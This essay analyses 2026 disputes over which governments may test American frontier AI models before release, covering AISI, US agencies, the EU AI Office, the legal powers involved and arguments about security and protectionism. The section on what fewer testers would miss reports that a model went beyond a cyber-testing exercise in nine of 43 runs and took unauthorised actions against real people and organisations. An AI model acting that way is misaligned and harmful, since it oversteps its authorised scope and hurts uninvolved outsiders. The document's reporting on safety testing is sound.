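Politico reported on 24 September, citing anonymous sources, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before AISI did. An unnamed senior administration official told the newspaper that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The next day an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request very probably existed, since officials on both sides accepted that it did, but neither government published its text. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

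The American official described the request as existing policy for "every new frontier model". The handling of Mythos 5.1 fits that description, but the British government said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. Both statements could be true if American agencies tested GPT-6 Astra first and left AISI enough time to test it before release. A rule that American agencies test first prevents AISI from testing before release only when the developer launches as soon as the American review ends. Under Trump's June order, that review can take up to 30 days, and a company with competitors may not want to wait for a second government.

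The evidence about the next launches is weaker. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the Opus 5.5 release as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Kelly relied on Politico for this, and neither company had confirmed it.

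The only source for the reported reversal is the Telegraph, which reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn its request. When The Straits Times carried Reuters' account the next day, Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It probably lasted longer, because Mythos 5.1 had come out more than three weeks before the Politico report.

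### The models of November

AISI very likely tested Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it on 9 November. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review published two days after the launch, the model's system card has a section on AISI's testing. Outside testers whose results appear in a system card normally have the model before the public does. The section is in the chapter on alignment, which covers whether a model behaves as its developers intend, not the one on cybersecurity. It is therefore weaker evidence that AISI could test the model's hacking abilities, the reason for Washington's concern.

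METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had access to Mythos 5.2 much earlier. It dated its observations to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release and one day before Politico's story (METR, 2026). Its agreement with Anthropic was unpaid and covered the automation of AI research. METR used the model through an online connection and received some further information from the company. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

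AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is unclear whether testing began before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, and AISI published its results on 1 December.

In either case AISI had deep access to the models, which it tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It has stronger defences than the network AISI used in April, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI expects to test models from other laboratories in future, which suggests that Mythos 5.2 had not yet been tested on the same network.

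The November tests fit the Telegraph's report that Washington had relented. They don't show whether American agencies still went first.

### What the AI Office can demand

The EU has had legal powers to obtain access to American models since 2 August 2026. In May, when the EU still had no access to Mythos, Regnier said the Commission would make sure to get access "if needed" once these powers took effect, LaCasse reports.

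Article 91 of the AI Act covers demands for documents, and Article 92 covers evaluations of the model itself. The AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the work. The Commission must give its reasons and a deadline when it demands access.

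This power is much less useful before a launch than after one, because the Act's duties begin only when a company places a model on the EU market. A company that offers a model only to American organisations can argue that it has not placed the model on that market.

Anthropic's way of releasing its models weakens that argument because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Europeans have been able to use Fable 5 since July. The AI Office could therefore demand access to the underlying model and argue that a proper evaluation requires a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic might reply that it sells Europeans only Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, and no court has ruled on the question.

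The AI Office's first formal requests, in August, were for information rather than access to a model. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 through months of talks. It is separate from the AI Office and works to improve Europe's cybersecurity, with no role in enforcing the AI Act's rules for these models.

### Consent and compulsion compared

AISI's access depends on companies' consent, and so far that has produced more testing than the EU's legal power, and earlier testing. The difference is clearest for the four Mythos models:

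| Model | AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview**, April | Tested before release | No access in April or May, then an offer in early June that lapsed within days |
| **Mythos 5**, 9 June | Tested by July, after the launch | ENISA began testing in September |
| **Mythos 5.1**, 1 September | No access before release | ENISA had no access when it began testing Mythos 5 |
| **Mythos 5.2**, 9 November | Very likely tested before release | No access publicly confirmed |

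The comparison is unfair to the EU in one respect, because AISI had been testing models for more than two years before the AI Office received its powers. EU bodies that have gained access to American models have also relied on the companies' consent. OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, and Anthropic agreed to let ENISA test Mythos 5. The record therefore shows that companies prefer some testers to others, but it is little evidence of how well the AI Office's power will work.

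RUSI notes that laboratories are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator, so its legal power to demand access may make voluntary cooperation harder to get. But a laboratory that knows about this power has less to gain by refusing a request.

### A model as a security asset

A model that can break into a well-defended network without help is useful to both attackers and defenders. If American agencies and companies get it first, they can repair their own systems before anyone else learns which flaws the model can find. Every organisation given access is another place from which a password or a list of unrepaired flaws could leak. Anthropic used similar reasoning in April, when it kept Mythos Preview to a limited group. AISI's results on Zero Energy support the view that such models are dangerous, even though narrow sharing would exclude AISI.

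This is a good argument for keeping the number of users small, but a weaker one for excluding AISI. An outside tester can often work as METR did, through a connection to the company's servers, without receiving a copy of the model. AISI also works with Britain's cyber defence agency, which is part of one of America's closest intelligence partners. American officials worried about leaks would have to explain why dozens of private companies were safer than AISI.

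Letting only Americans search for flaws also protects less than it seems to, because American banks depend on suppliers and customers abroad, whose systems would stay exposed for longer. RUSI adds that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with closed models on cyber tests, though closed models still lead at the hardest kinds of attack. If so, the head start from restricted access is useful only until others catch up.

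### Testing as government from abroad

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, thought the loss of Mythos 5.1 was "just the start", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. According to The Next Web, Americans could then see a British-led group of testing institutes as an attempt to govern their technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than the next two years "unserious".

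AISI influences American products, because when a developer fixes a weakness that AISI found, Americans get the changed model too. But the developer decides whether to make the change. Americans who dislike foreign rules have more reason to worry about the AI Office, which can order a developer to change its model.

The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's online speech law instead, suggesting that Britain might get American software sooner if it were not "the global leader in censorship". Although AISI has no part in enforcing that law, withholding models from AISI could still put pressure on the British government. But the administration official who defended the September request gave a security reason and did not mention speech.

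### What fewer testers would miss

AISI's summer tests, in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, are the best evidence that an outside tester can find something important. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

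In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said it was less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. AISI's report of 4 August was one of several such disclosures. Less than a month after that report, Anthropic released its next Mythos model without AISI having tested it.

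METR did test Mythos 5.1, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's assessment of how far the model could automate AI research. Whether the model attacks strangers during a hacking exercise is a separate question, so METR's work could not replace AISI's. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, could in principle do similar work, but Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, noted that AISI has more capacity overall. He called the exclusion a "worrying precedent".

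The number of runs matters as well as the number of testers. If every run had a nine in 43 chance of going wrong, a tester who made only three runs would have seen nothing wrong about half the time. One well-funded American agency could make many runs, which is partly an argument for giving CAISI more money. Foreign institutes add different methods, and staff who have not worked with the same developers and officials.

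More testing also has drawbacks. The permissive conditions that AISI's *Incident Report* describes exposed the fault, but they also let the model reach outsiders who had not agreed to take part. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI and Anthropic kept working on the incident during the autumn and published separate investigations of it on 23 October.

### Whether a law would be more dependable

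Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A legal duty would help when a developer refuses testing only because it is inconvenient. It would also treat developers alike, whereas voluntary testing exposes the most cooperative developer to the most criticism.

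A British or European duty to give access to models would be less useful against the US government. If the AI Office demanded access to a new model and the Commerce Department forbade the developer to show it to foreigners, the company would have to break one law or the other. It would probably obey the US government, which can prosecute its executives and block all its exports. Europe could then fine the company or shut the model out of its market, but it still would not have tested the model. The June order went further by taking away models that foreigners were already using.

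Only an American law or an agreement with the United States could make foreign testing dependable. An American law could require testing by CAISI and let CAISI share the results, or the model itself, with allied institutes. RUSI wants common standards on who gets access and why, partly because a government can easily pressure a laboratory that negotiates alone.

### Protectionism in the other direction

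American officials accuse the EU of writing rules that burden American companies because they are American. In 2026 Europeans could make a similar complaint about Washington. The directive of 12 June explicitly distinguished people by nationality, unlike the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Chatham House counts the "unpredictability and protectionism" of American policy among the barriers to international cooperation. In September, according to the Financial Times, British officials feared a protectionist shift among American AI companies.

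The word does not fit perfectly, because the June directive did not shield American AI developers from competition. It took Anthropic's newest products off the market, which gave Mistral or a Chinese developer a chance to win its customers, and it did not keep European models out of the United States.

The restrictions look more protectionist if Mythos is treated as a tool that other industries need. An American bank or software company with early access can find flaws in its own software months before a European rival can. In a similar dispute, the United States, the EU and Japan complained that China's export limits on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, favoured Chinese manufacturers, and in 2014 the World Trade Organization ruled against China. Washington would answer that a hacking tool is a real security matter, and trade law makes exceptions for security. But the Commission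 also cites security to justify the ownership rules in its cloud proposal, CADA, which American companies call protectionist.

The Commission had published that proposal nine days before the June directive, when the danger that Washington might switch off a technology Europeans relied on was still mostly hypothetical. Europeans then lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, as did Americans. CADA's ownership levels would not have prevented this, because the ban on access by foreign nationals would still have applied to a ministry using Fable 5 on a European-owned cloud.

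The alternative is for Europeans to have capable models of their own. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French MEP, argued in May that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see". RUSI reports that a group of companies in Britain, including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, has announced plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". AISI would find a British model easier to test, but would not learn from it what the American models can do.
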